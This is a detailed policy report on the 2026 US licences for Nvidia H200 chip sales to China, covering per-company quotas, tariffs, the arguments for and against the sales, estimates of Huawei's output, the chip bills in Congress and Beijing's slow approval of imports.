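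On 14 May Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the licensing terms let each approved customer buy up to 75,000 chips. In August The Standard, citing the Financial Times, put the limit at 100,000 H200s each. BIS has published neither number. Officials may have raised the limit over the summer or given some companies more than others, or one of the reports may be wrong. The Reuters figure is somewhat better supported because it matches what Bloomberg reported two months earlier.

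Nvidia described the licences differently in its report for the quarter to April, writing that the government had begun in February to license "small amounts of H200 products to specific China-based customers". An allowance of 75,000 chips does not seem small, so the first licences may have covered fewer, with the limit for each buyer as a ceiling on later ones. If so, a company with a licence may not have permission to buy the full 75,000.

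Reuters named Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds servers for many brands, as an approved distributor alongside Lenovo. Both companies can supply the complete servers a buyer needs, with processors, cooling and network connections. The tariff also covers imported servers that contain H200s, so the point at which a distributor installs the chips could affect the amount of duty.

Distributors add a step at which chips could be diverted, and they make it harder to check whether a buyer has stayed within the limit. If a company buys 40,000 chips from Nvidia, 30,000 through Lenovo and 10,000 from AMD, each order is well under the 75,000 limit, but the total is 80,000. Nvidia can add up the sales under its own licence, but only BIS can combine them with AMD's.

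### What 75,000 chips amount to

The Deccan Chronicle reports a price of around $27,000 for each H200. The table is based on that price and on the assumption that customs officials value the chips at the same amount.

| | 75,000 H200s | 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | 1.19 billion | 1.58 billion |
| Number of H20s with the same total TPP | about 501,000 | about 669,000 |
| Number of Blackwell chips with the same total TPP | about 30,000 | about 40,000 |
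| Price | $2.03 billion | $2.70 billion |
| Tariff at 25 percent | $506 million | $675 million |

For the smaller order, the total TPP is 75,000 × 15,832, the total price is 75,000 × $27,000, and the tariff is a quarter of that price. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, each chip would cost the buyer $33,750.

The 75,000 H200s that one company may buy would have about a third of the computing power of all the H20s that Nvidia made in 2024 and 2025. That is also 4.7 times as many chips as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model, although a buyer would probably spread its H200s over several sites and use many of them to run models rather than train them. The comparison with Blackwell uses that chip's 8-bit speed, so it understates Blackwell's advantage over the H200 where developers use 4-bit arithmetic.

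If ten companies each bought 75,000 chips, the total would be 750,000, worth about $20 billion, with about $5 billion in tariffs. That is below a national cap of roughly 1 million. If each bought 100,000, they would reach the cap, and sales to ZTE and other later buyers would push the total over it unless Nvidia had sold more H200s in the United States than CNAS estimated. BIS therefore might not be able to let every company buy up to its individual limit.

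The full 75,000 chips would cost ZTE about $2.5 billion with the tariff, more than twice its 2024 profit of $1.16 billion. Servers, networks and buildings would add to that. Either ZTE wanted far fewer chips or it expected other companies to pay to use them.

### The confidential terms

The rule sets the minimum conditions for a favourable review, and agencies can add others to an individual licence. A former Commerce official told Reuters, in the story The Standard carried in February, that the department usually sends a draft licence with proposed conditions to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Once they agree, Commerce can show the conditions to the applicant. The applicant may suggest changes, which the agencies must also approve.

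Nvidia objected to some of the terms during these talks, saying that it was only an intermediary and could not accept or reject conditions without its customers, and that the terms had to be "commercially practical". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, answered on 10 February that the terms were "very detailed", that his department had worked them out with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions, Lutnick deferred to the president.

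Nobody outside the process can compare those detailed terms with the published rule. Under the 2018 export control law, information about licence applications is generally secret unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Members of Congress also had trouble getting basic numbers. In a letter published in May 2026, Senator Chris Coons asked Lutnick how many H200s the department had licensed for China, how many more it planned to license and how many had been shipped (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). He had questioned Lutnick about H200 exports at a hearing two weeks earlier.

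Some terms of ZTE's purchase can only be inferred. The Reuters report of 14 July, carried by The Standard, named ZTE Kangxun as a permitted buyer but gave no quantity or conditions. If BIS approved the sale under the January policy, as seems almost certain, Nvidia had to certify or promise to certify that Kangxun was not a military user, describe its security and customer screening, and name any cloud customers in the eight listed places. The chips would also have to pass through an American laboratory, and the tariff would apply to them.

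It isn't public how many chips Kangxun could buy, whether it had to go through a distributor, or whether officials added conditions because of ZTE's record. It also isn't public whether ZTE could put H200s into servers and sell them to other Chinese companies. The published rule suggests it couldn't, since BIS presumes denial for transfers within China, but a licence could name ZTE's customers and allow those sales.

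## The case for and against selling H200s to China

Because the terms of each licence were secret, people outside the government argued mostly about the policy as a whole. The administration and its critics both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and to keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China. They disagreed about what would happen if China could not buy the H200 either. Supporters of the sales expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to take Nvidia's customers and grow stronger, while opponents expected China to run short of computing power.

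### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales mainly argue that blocking them helps Huawei. Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei if they can, which gives Huawei more money to improve its chips and gets the developers' programmers used to its software instead of Nvidia's. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, argued that shipping advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from redoubling their efforts to catch up, BusinessWorld reported.

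Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, holds a broader version of this view. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States does best when the rest of the world builds its AI systems on American technology. He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. In November 2025 he had told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then revised this to say that it was "nanoseconds behind America". If China is that close, refusing to sell it chips would deprive Nvidia of a large market while gaining the United States very little time.

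Some people who don't sell chips agreed. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, pointed out that Beijing had banned Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, soon after the US allowed H20 sales again. ITIF concluded that Beijing preferred its companies to use Chinese chips, even inferior ones, and that the American ban had therefore helped Beijing achieve this.

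Sales would also help pay for American research. Lawfare summarised the administration's theory that sales would earn billions for American chipmakers, and a 25 percent tariff for the Treasury, instead of leaving the market to Chinese suppliers. McGuire notes that Nvidia got 20 to 25 percent of its revenue from China before the export controls. Selling 750,000 H200s would bring in about $20 billion, part of which Nvidia could spend on designing its next chips.

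That argument is strongest for the H200s Nvidia already had in stock. Making more would take up factory capacity, and McGuire writes that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. Nvidia could probably have used that capacity to make and sell other products, so sales to China would add less to its revenue than their full value.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave the administration's fullest public defence of the sales at a House Science Committee hearing on 14 January 2026. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressed that China would not get Blackwell or its successor, Rubin, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. He also said that the United States was not "opening the floodgates", because quantities were capped, and that Chinese companies could not use H200s to build data centres abroad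 that would compete with Amazon's. When Bill Foster, a Democrat, asked about nuclear weapons design and military logistics, Kratsios said that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these".

At the same hearing, Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, welcomed the sales as good for business and a way to keep American chips "the standard".

### The case against selling

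On the same day, Matt Pottinger, Jon Finer and Oren Cass spoke against the sales at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Pottinger served in Trump's first administration, Finer served in Biden's, and Cass is an economist who founded the conservative think tank American Compass.

Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, accepted that China has excellent engineers and plenty of data and electricity, but argued that it lacks advanced chips and that selling it H200s would relieve its one serious shortage. Most of his evidence came from Chinese sources. At a meeting in Beijing four days earlier, Lin Junyang, a senior AI scientist at Alibaba, had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, because of the gap in computing power. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thought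 the gap with the United States "might even be widening".

These remarks are more persuasive than an American official's guess because the speakers knew what their own companies could buy. But they had some reason to stress the shortage, since Chinese companies were asking Beijing to allow H200 imports.

*Written Statement of Jon Finer* (Finer, 2026) gives a diplomat's account of how Chinese officials gradually moved American technology controls from a secondary complaint to the top of their list, alongside Taiwan. That shift suggests the controls hurt, though it does not show how much.

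The military argument applies even if only civilian companies buy the chips, because a company can train a model in its own data centre and the Chinese army can then use it. Pottinger expected H200s to help China with nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, drones, electronic warfare and simulations for planning military operations. In a letter to Jeffrey Kessler on 22 December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, wrote that developers were using the H200 to build "frontier AI systems with military applications". They asked for details of each approved licence within 48 hours (Yang, 2025, *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*).

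Kratsios was right that China already had chips that could do military work, but that answers only part of the question. Some military tasks need few chips, and China could get those anyway. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands, so a large legal supply would make much more difference there.

Opponents also doubted that the licence conditions would work inside China. Pottinger called them "a valiant effort, but not nearly enough". The record on smuggling supports him. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by another former Trump official, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate was about 660,000, or a third of China's AI computing power. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang himself told senators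 in December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

Smuggling also weakens the case for a ban, because some chips would reach China even under one. But smugglers have to buy through front companies and hide the shipments, while a licensed buyer can order tens of thousands of chips openly and get them serviced.

Several critics objected to how Trump had reached the decision. Meeks told the January hearing that the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". Finer said that the Biden administration had refused to discuss security controls in trade talks. Trump had already mixed security controls with trade in 2018, when he rescued ZTE during a trade dispute.

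### How many chips Huawei can make

The White House took a generous view of Huawei. Bloomberg reported that officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of linked Ascend 910C chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. It also reported that they had estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, quoted the report in a letter to Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025. He thought the officials had drawn the wrong conclusion (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

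He objected that the CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to compete with an Nvidia system that uses 72. China has few chips, so every CloudMatrix uses up a large part of its supply. McGuire calculated that even on very optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected China to make about 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 for Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thought Huawei could make enough processor silicon for many more but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked the fast memory each one needs. The United States had restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

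The estimates for 2026 diverge further because they use different methods. McGuire started from the highest published figures for 2025 and assumed rapid growth, which gave 1 million Huawei chips in his middle case and 2 million in his high case. The Institute for Progress, where Khan and colleagues work, started from how many processors and memory stacks Chinese factories could produce. It estimated computing power equal to only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip), or roughly 200,000 to 530,000 910Cs.

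The lower estimates look more credible because Huawei's past output depended partly on foreign factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly 3 million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, after a front company placed the orders. These dies gave China about as much computing power as 1 million H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). According to Moolenaar's letter, the analysis firm TechInsights also found parts from TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Once that stock runs out, Huawei will have to rely on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose production technology is several years behind TSMC's.

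Output could still rise quickly from this low level. Khan and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as much silicon for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power on paper than Huawei's 910C, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. The difference is larger in practice. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as the H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but slower memory. Huawei's software also fails more often than Nvidia's, particularly when many chips work together.

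Huawei did not expect to catch up soon either. Under its published plans, its new chips for 2026 would have less processing power than the 910C, and it would not have a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Feith told senators in June 2026 that the first of the new chips, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and was still behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

Chinese companies also seem to have doubted that Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as the White House believed, since they ordered more than 2 million H200s.

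### How much computing power the H200s would add

The effect of the sales depends on how many chips China would have without them. The calculation below assumes that ten licensed buyers each take 75,000 H200s, the lower of the two reported limits, and converts everything to B300s using 8-bit speeds:

- One H200 equals 1,979 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.40 of a B300.
- 750,000 H200s therefore equal about 297,000 B300s.
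- One 910C equals 0.40 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.30 of a B300.

The Institute for Progress expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, according to Feith. Dividing that number by China's supply, with and without the H200s, gives the American lead.

| Estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 | In B300s | American lead without H200s | American lead with 750,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
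| Institute for Progress, low | 62,000 | 111 times | 19 times |
| Institute for Progress, high | 160,000 | 43 times | 15 times |
| McGuire, middle case (1 million chips) | 300,000 | 23 times | 12 times |
| White House ("a few million", taken as 3 million) | 900,000 | 8 times | 6 times |

The last two rows treat every Huawei chip as a 910C. This overstates Huawei's computing power in McGuire's case, since he expected half of the chips to be the weaker new model. The table leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it counts American chips sold to other countries as part of the American lead.

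The licensed H200s would give China two to five times as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year, according to the Institute for Progress's figures. The White House's estimate of Huawei's output is higher, so by its figures the H200s would add only a third. Officials who believed the higher estimate had a consistent reason to think the sales fairly harmless, but that estimate was probably wrong.

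If ZTE bought its full allowance of 75,000 H200s, it would gain computing power equal to between a fifth and a half of what the Institute for Progress expected Huawei to produce for all of China in 2026.

Even so, the United States would keep a large lead in every row. The most alarming published estimates assumed much bigger sales. Khan and colleagues expected the United States to obtain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if China got no American chips. They estimated that unlimited H200 exports would reduce that ratio to 1.3 to 4.0 if developers used 8-bit arithmetic, or 2.1 to 6.7 if American developers made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit mode. The ranges reflect uncertainty about Chinese demand and about how far Nvidia's suppliers could expand production.

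McGuire assumed sales of 3 million H200s in 2026, which would give China more computing power than he thought it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. If four companies split the chips equally and each put its share in one data centre, each centre would be about three times as powerful as the largest in the world in late 2025, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI.

Both studies came out in December 2025, before BIS capped sales at about 1 million chips in total and 75,000 to 100,000 per company. Under those limits, neither scenario could happen legally. An allowance of 75,000 H200s is about a quarter of the size of the xAI data centre. The per-company limit may therefore matter more than the national cap, because a developer needs many chips in one system to train a leading model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that the decisive factor is how much of its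 computing power China can concentrate, rather than how much it has in total.

CSIS also gives a much smaller figure for the American lead, about three to one. It estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips installed and China 4.6 million. These totals give every chip equal weight regardless of its computing power, and they include chips from earlier years, when China could buy more freely. The table above adjusts for computing power and covers only one year's production.

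The licensed chips look like a significant but not overwhelming addition to China's computing power. If the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents were a third of that power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million H100 equivalents. Adding 750,000 H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s, would increase it by a little under 40 percent. But the smuggling estimate is so uncertain that the true increase could be much larger or smaller.

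The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2025 that the important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand H200s or several million. The reported licensing terms cap sales at a number between the two, which Chinese companies could reach only if Beijing let the chips in.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for China than it might seem. Khan and colleagues estimated that a Chinese developer could match an American training system by using more H200s, at about 50 percent extra cost. For running models, the H200 was close to Blackwell in value for money on many tasks, though Blackwell was up to five times better on those that suited it most. They expected the Chinese government to cover part of the extra cost.

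### Whether sales hold back Chinese chipmakers

The evidence so far suggests that Chinese companies don't invest less in their own chips when they can buy American ones, contrary to what Sacks's argument implies. Nvidia sold China the H800 in 2023 and large numbers of H20s in 2024 and 2025, and Huawei kept expanding throughout. Pottinger estimated that the Chinese government had put $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and noted that it set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025, the month Trump approved H200 sales to China.

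Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken China's determination to develop its own, and that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Finer wrote that he knew of no evidence that China would slow down if it got better American chips.

H200s also may not replace Huawei's chips in the short run, because Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand and could still sell everything it makes. Moolenaar's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's factory capacity to put Huawei's orders first. If Huawei's supply catches up with demand, Beijing can still require state bodies and important industries to buy Chinese chips.

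Supporters can reply that the controls have helped Huawei. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a polemic against the controls, reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and that the company expected $12 billion in 2026. Some of those customers would surely have chosen Nvidia if they could. Feith thinks Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway. He argues that China has also built leading industries in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail, none of which the United States tried to restrict in a comparable way.

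No clean test exists, because the American controls, the Chinese subsidies and the AI boom all came at about the same time. Beijing's behaviour is probably the best evidence for supporters of the sales. It has blocked imports of chips that Chinese companies badly want, presumably because it thinks the imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers. McGuire believed that the ban on H20s was a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was a reasonable guess in December 2025, but it became less plausible in January 2026, when customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country either.

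Beijing's resistance is another problem for supporters, because the sales can make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing allows it. Asked in December 2025 whether China would accept the H200, Huang said, "We have no clue", according to the Taipei Times (2025). ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes a split between experts who wanted to buy the best foreign chips so that Chinese AI would not fall behind and those who wanted to rely on domestic ones. If Beijing lets in just enough H200s to cover the shortage and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei, China gets the computing power without becoming dependent on Nvidia.

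AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which American companies could sell chips that match the best ones China can already make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers much better chips than they have now. The H200 would not qualify until a comparable Huawei chip became widely available, probably in 2028. The H20 would be harder to judge because it has far less processing power than Huawei's 910C but more memory bandwidth.

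### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. RAND described a narrowing gap in May 2025, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. Supporters of the sales can fairly ask what the controls have achieved if China can build such good models anyway.

Part of the answer is that Chinese developers have used smuggled chips and rented computing power in other countries. Feith also describes distillation, in which a developer sends huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, but it works only while someone else is ahead. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on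 Nvidia chips.

A comparison of the best models also doesn't measure how many customers a company can serve or how many research ideas it can test, both of which depend partly on computing power. The Carnegie Endowment argues that these advantages build on each other, because more chips lead to better products, which bring in revenue for more research.

The H200's value for training also declines quickly. McGuire estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a system just large enough to train a leading model one year would supply about a quarter of the computing power needed the next. Supporters of the sales can argue that older chips therefore pose a limited threat, while opponents see the trend as meaning that China's shortage will get worse every year unless the United States relieves it. Which argument matters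 more depends on whether the United States would stop at one batch of H200s or keep selling China each generation of chips as it aged.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had tried to limit chip sales before Trump approved the H200. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Negotiators removed the act in December after the White House resisted it, according to a report by The Hill reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). BIS then put a similar priority for American orders into its January rule.

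Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump approved the H200 sales. The bill would let Congress review exports of advanced chips, somewhat as it can already review weapons exports. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would have 30 days to review and possibly block a licence (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026). Sacks opposed the bill, but Mast's committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Mast had defended the safeguards on H200 sales a week earlier, so members who voted for the bill did not necessarily oppose the sales.

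The committee's version also banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Jim Banks, a Republican senator, presented the ban as support for the president. On 14 July, the day Reuters reported ZTE's licence, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that the Senate's new defence bill would include the act and "codify" Trump's own restrictions. Two related bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, were also due to be included. Beijing condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

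The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to MeriTalk. The chip measures then needed the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he questioned Huang at a hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add all three bills to the final defence package.

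| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | Agreed for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the final defence bill |
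| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines in China, after giving allies 150 days to adopt matching rules | Agreed for the final defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers priority over Chinese ones | Removed from the previous defence bill in December 2025 |

The AI OVERWATCH Act had become somewhat weaker, since its minimum ban on Blackwell sales had shrunk from two years to 18 months. Nvidia's public position had also changed. Banks complained at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and that Huang was "now" in favour.

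None of the bills would ban the H200 outright. The review period could cover future H200 licences, but blocking one might be difficult. To stop an arms sale, both chambers of Congress have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. If the final law uses the same procedure, opponents would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to stop a sale the president supports. It is also unclear whether Congress could reopen licences BIS had already granted, including the one that names ZTE Kangxun. Neither chamber had voted on the final defence bill by 5 December.

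## Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing, January to July 2026

In the first half of 2026 the United States approved a growing number of Chinese companies to buy H200s, but hardly any chips arrived. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a House committee that the quantity shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

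For most of this period, either the US licence or the Chinese import approval was missing or came with terms that Nvidia or its customers did not accept.

| 2026 | US licences | Chinese import approval | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | New rule takes effect; applications pending | Customs block, then conditional approval for four companies | None |
| February | First licence, for small amounts | Conditions unsettled | None |
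| March | Licences for "many customers" | Reported for many customers, by one source | None |
| May | About ten buyers cleared | Withheld | None |
| Early July | No change reported | Limited purchases planned | Very few by 14 July |

### The January block

Chinese regulators began planning their own controls within days of President Trump's December 2025 announcement. Buyers would probably have to apply for permission and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to a Financial Times report cited in Firstpost's *China to keep an eye on what Nvidia sells* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions, H200 cleared for China under tight controls* reports that officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted.

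In early January, Chinese authorities asked companies to suspend their purchase plans while the government decided on terms, according to The Information, an American technology news site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that week that he did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing and would treat purchase orders as the sign of approval, RTÉ reported. Orders turned out to be a poor guide to whether the chips could enter China.

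On 13 January, the day BIS released its new rule, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week customs authorities also told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that the chips could not enter China. One person briefed on the matter said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was permanent, but they were discussing exemptions for research and universities.

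The block soon led some of Nvidia's suppliers to stop making parts for the H200, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify. Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders from China, and its suppliers had been working around the clock so that it could ship as early as March.

Even at this stage, Beijing was drafting rules that would allow limited purchases, according to *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions* (Çelebi, 2026), so it does not seem to have wanted a complete ban.

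### Conditional approval for 400,000 chips

Two weeks after the customs block, China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, four people told Reuters. One of them said the approval came during Huang's visit to China. Other companies were queuing for later approvals.

The approvals came with conditions that officials were still deciding. A fifth source said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning their approvals into orders. DeepSeek received the same kind of approval a few days later, according to Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had received no such information and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

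Both accounts could be true. Chinese ministries may have agreed in principle to let four companies buy the chips while the seller had no document to get a shipment through customs.

The American side was not ready either. Nvidia reported its first H200 licence for China only in February, for small amounts to specific customers. Early that month the State Department was pushing for tighter terms, according to ETO, and Nvidia was still objecting to some of them. So for a few weeks, China had approved buyers whom Nvidia could not yet supply under US law.

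If the reported numbers are right, Beijing also approved more H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent than the US would let them buy. The US limit, reported later, was 75,000 chips per buyer, or 225,000 for the three companies, little more than half of what Beijing had approved.

### How China decides on each purchase

China did not publish a rule for H200 imports comparable to the one BIS issued in January. Outsiders know about its process mostly from unnamed people at the companies involved, so the details are less certain than those of the American system.

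In January, China's industry and commerce ministries granted the approvals, according to Reuters, and one source said that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, was deciding the conditions. By August the NDRC was reviewing every purchase case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Customs officers can then enforce the decision at the border.

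Like BIS, the NDRC judges each buyer separately, but it uses different criteria. BIS considers whether the chips could reach China's military, while the NDRC considers how many chips a company needs, what it needs them for, and why a Chinese chip would not do. A company can pass one review and fail the other. A university laboratory with military research contracts might appeal to the NDRC but worry BIS, and an internet company that only wants to run its chatbot more cheaply might satisfy BIS but not the NDRC.

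In January, Bloomberg reported that China would bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from using the H200 because of security concerns, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

In late January, Reuters reported that officials had also discussed a proposal to make companies buy Chinese chips alongside their H200s. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that the first approvals already set a fixed ratio of 70 percent Nvidia products to 30 percent domestic ones. The two reports appeared a day apart. The ratio was probably provisional, since several sources told Reuters that the conditions were still open.

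If the ratio counted chips, a purchase of 400,000 H200s would have required buying about 171,000 Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of roughly 200,000 to 530,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, so three companies would have had to buy between a third and most of that output. Huawei could already sell everything it made, so the rule would not have increased its sales much in the short run. But it would have forced China's best AI developers to adapt their software to domestic chips, which Chinese chipmakers arguably need more than extra sales.

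### The March reports

On 17 March Huang told reporters at Nvidia's annual conference in California that the company had licences for "many customers in China" and had received purchase orders. Nvidia was restarting production of the chip, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the company had said it did not know whether China would allow any imports. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s to China.

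Huang's remark was about American licences, but he also told CNBC that Nvidia now had clearance from both countries. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Beijing had granted licences for many customers. Another source, at a Chinese company, said Nvidia had told the company to go ahead and order. That source did not know whether the Chinese government had given final approval. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics".

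Later events make the claim of Chinese clearance look wrong or at least premature. In July Reuters wrote that Chinese officials had so far withheld approval, in a story that also mentioned its March report. The March source may have mistaken permission to place an order for permission to import. Or Beijing may have approved the purchases and then changed its mind, which would fit what Reuters heard in May.

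### Ten buyers and no deliveries

On 14 May Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and that Nvidia had not delivered any. Aaj News published the full story as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The story's three main sources were people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

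This source also said that changes on the American side had partly caused the shift in China, but did not make clear what had changed. Beijing may therefore not have been solely responsible for the holdup. The US conditions were also demanding for Chinese buyers, who could have had their own reasons to hesitate.

Howard Lutnick told senators in April that China's central government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". The administration had an interest in blaming China for the delay, but Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, also said in May that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports. She said the H200 had earned nothing in China, and Nvidia left Chinese sales of the chip out of its forecast. Kress's caution is better evidence than Huang's optimism in March, because investors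 can hold a company to account for a misleading forecast.

The Reuters report came out while Trump was in Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping. Trump had added Huang to the American delegation late and picked him up in Alaska on the way, which raised hopes that Trump and Xi would settle the matter.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said on 15 May that chip export controls were "not a major topic" and that officials had not discussed them at the leaders' meeting. He said whether to allow H200 imports was a "sovereign decision" for China, according to Hunnicutt (2026). Trump told reporters on the flight home that China had not approved deliveries because "they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips.

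Beijing was silent on chip controls at the summit, although it had demanded for years that Washington loosen them. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, argued in its note *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) that the controls now helped Beijing by forcing companies to work with Chinese chips, and that China could live with the existing restrictions as long as the United States did not suddenly tighten them. This reading is plausible, and it weakens the idea that H200 licences were valuable to Washington in negotiations, because the United States gains little by offering something Beijing is already refusing.

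### Why Beijing held back

China's main reason was to protect its own chipmakers. A new chip gets better partly through use, as customers find faults, programmers write software for it, and revenue pays for the next design. If the largest Chinese AI companies could all buy H200s freely, Huawei and smaller rivals such as Cambricon would lose many of the customers they could learn most from. ETO found this concern throughout Chinese official commentary, including in the state newspaper Economic Daily, which noted that domestic AI chips were already on government procurement lists.

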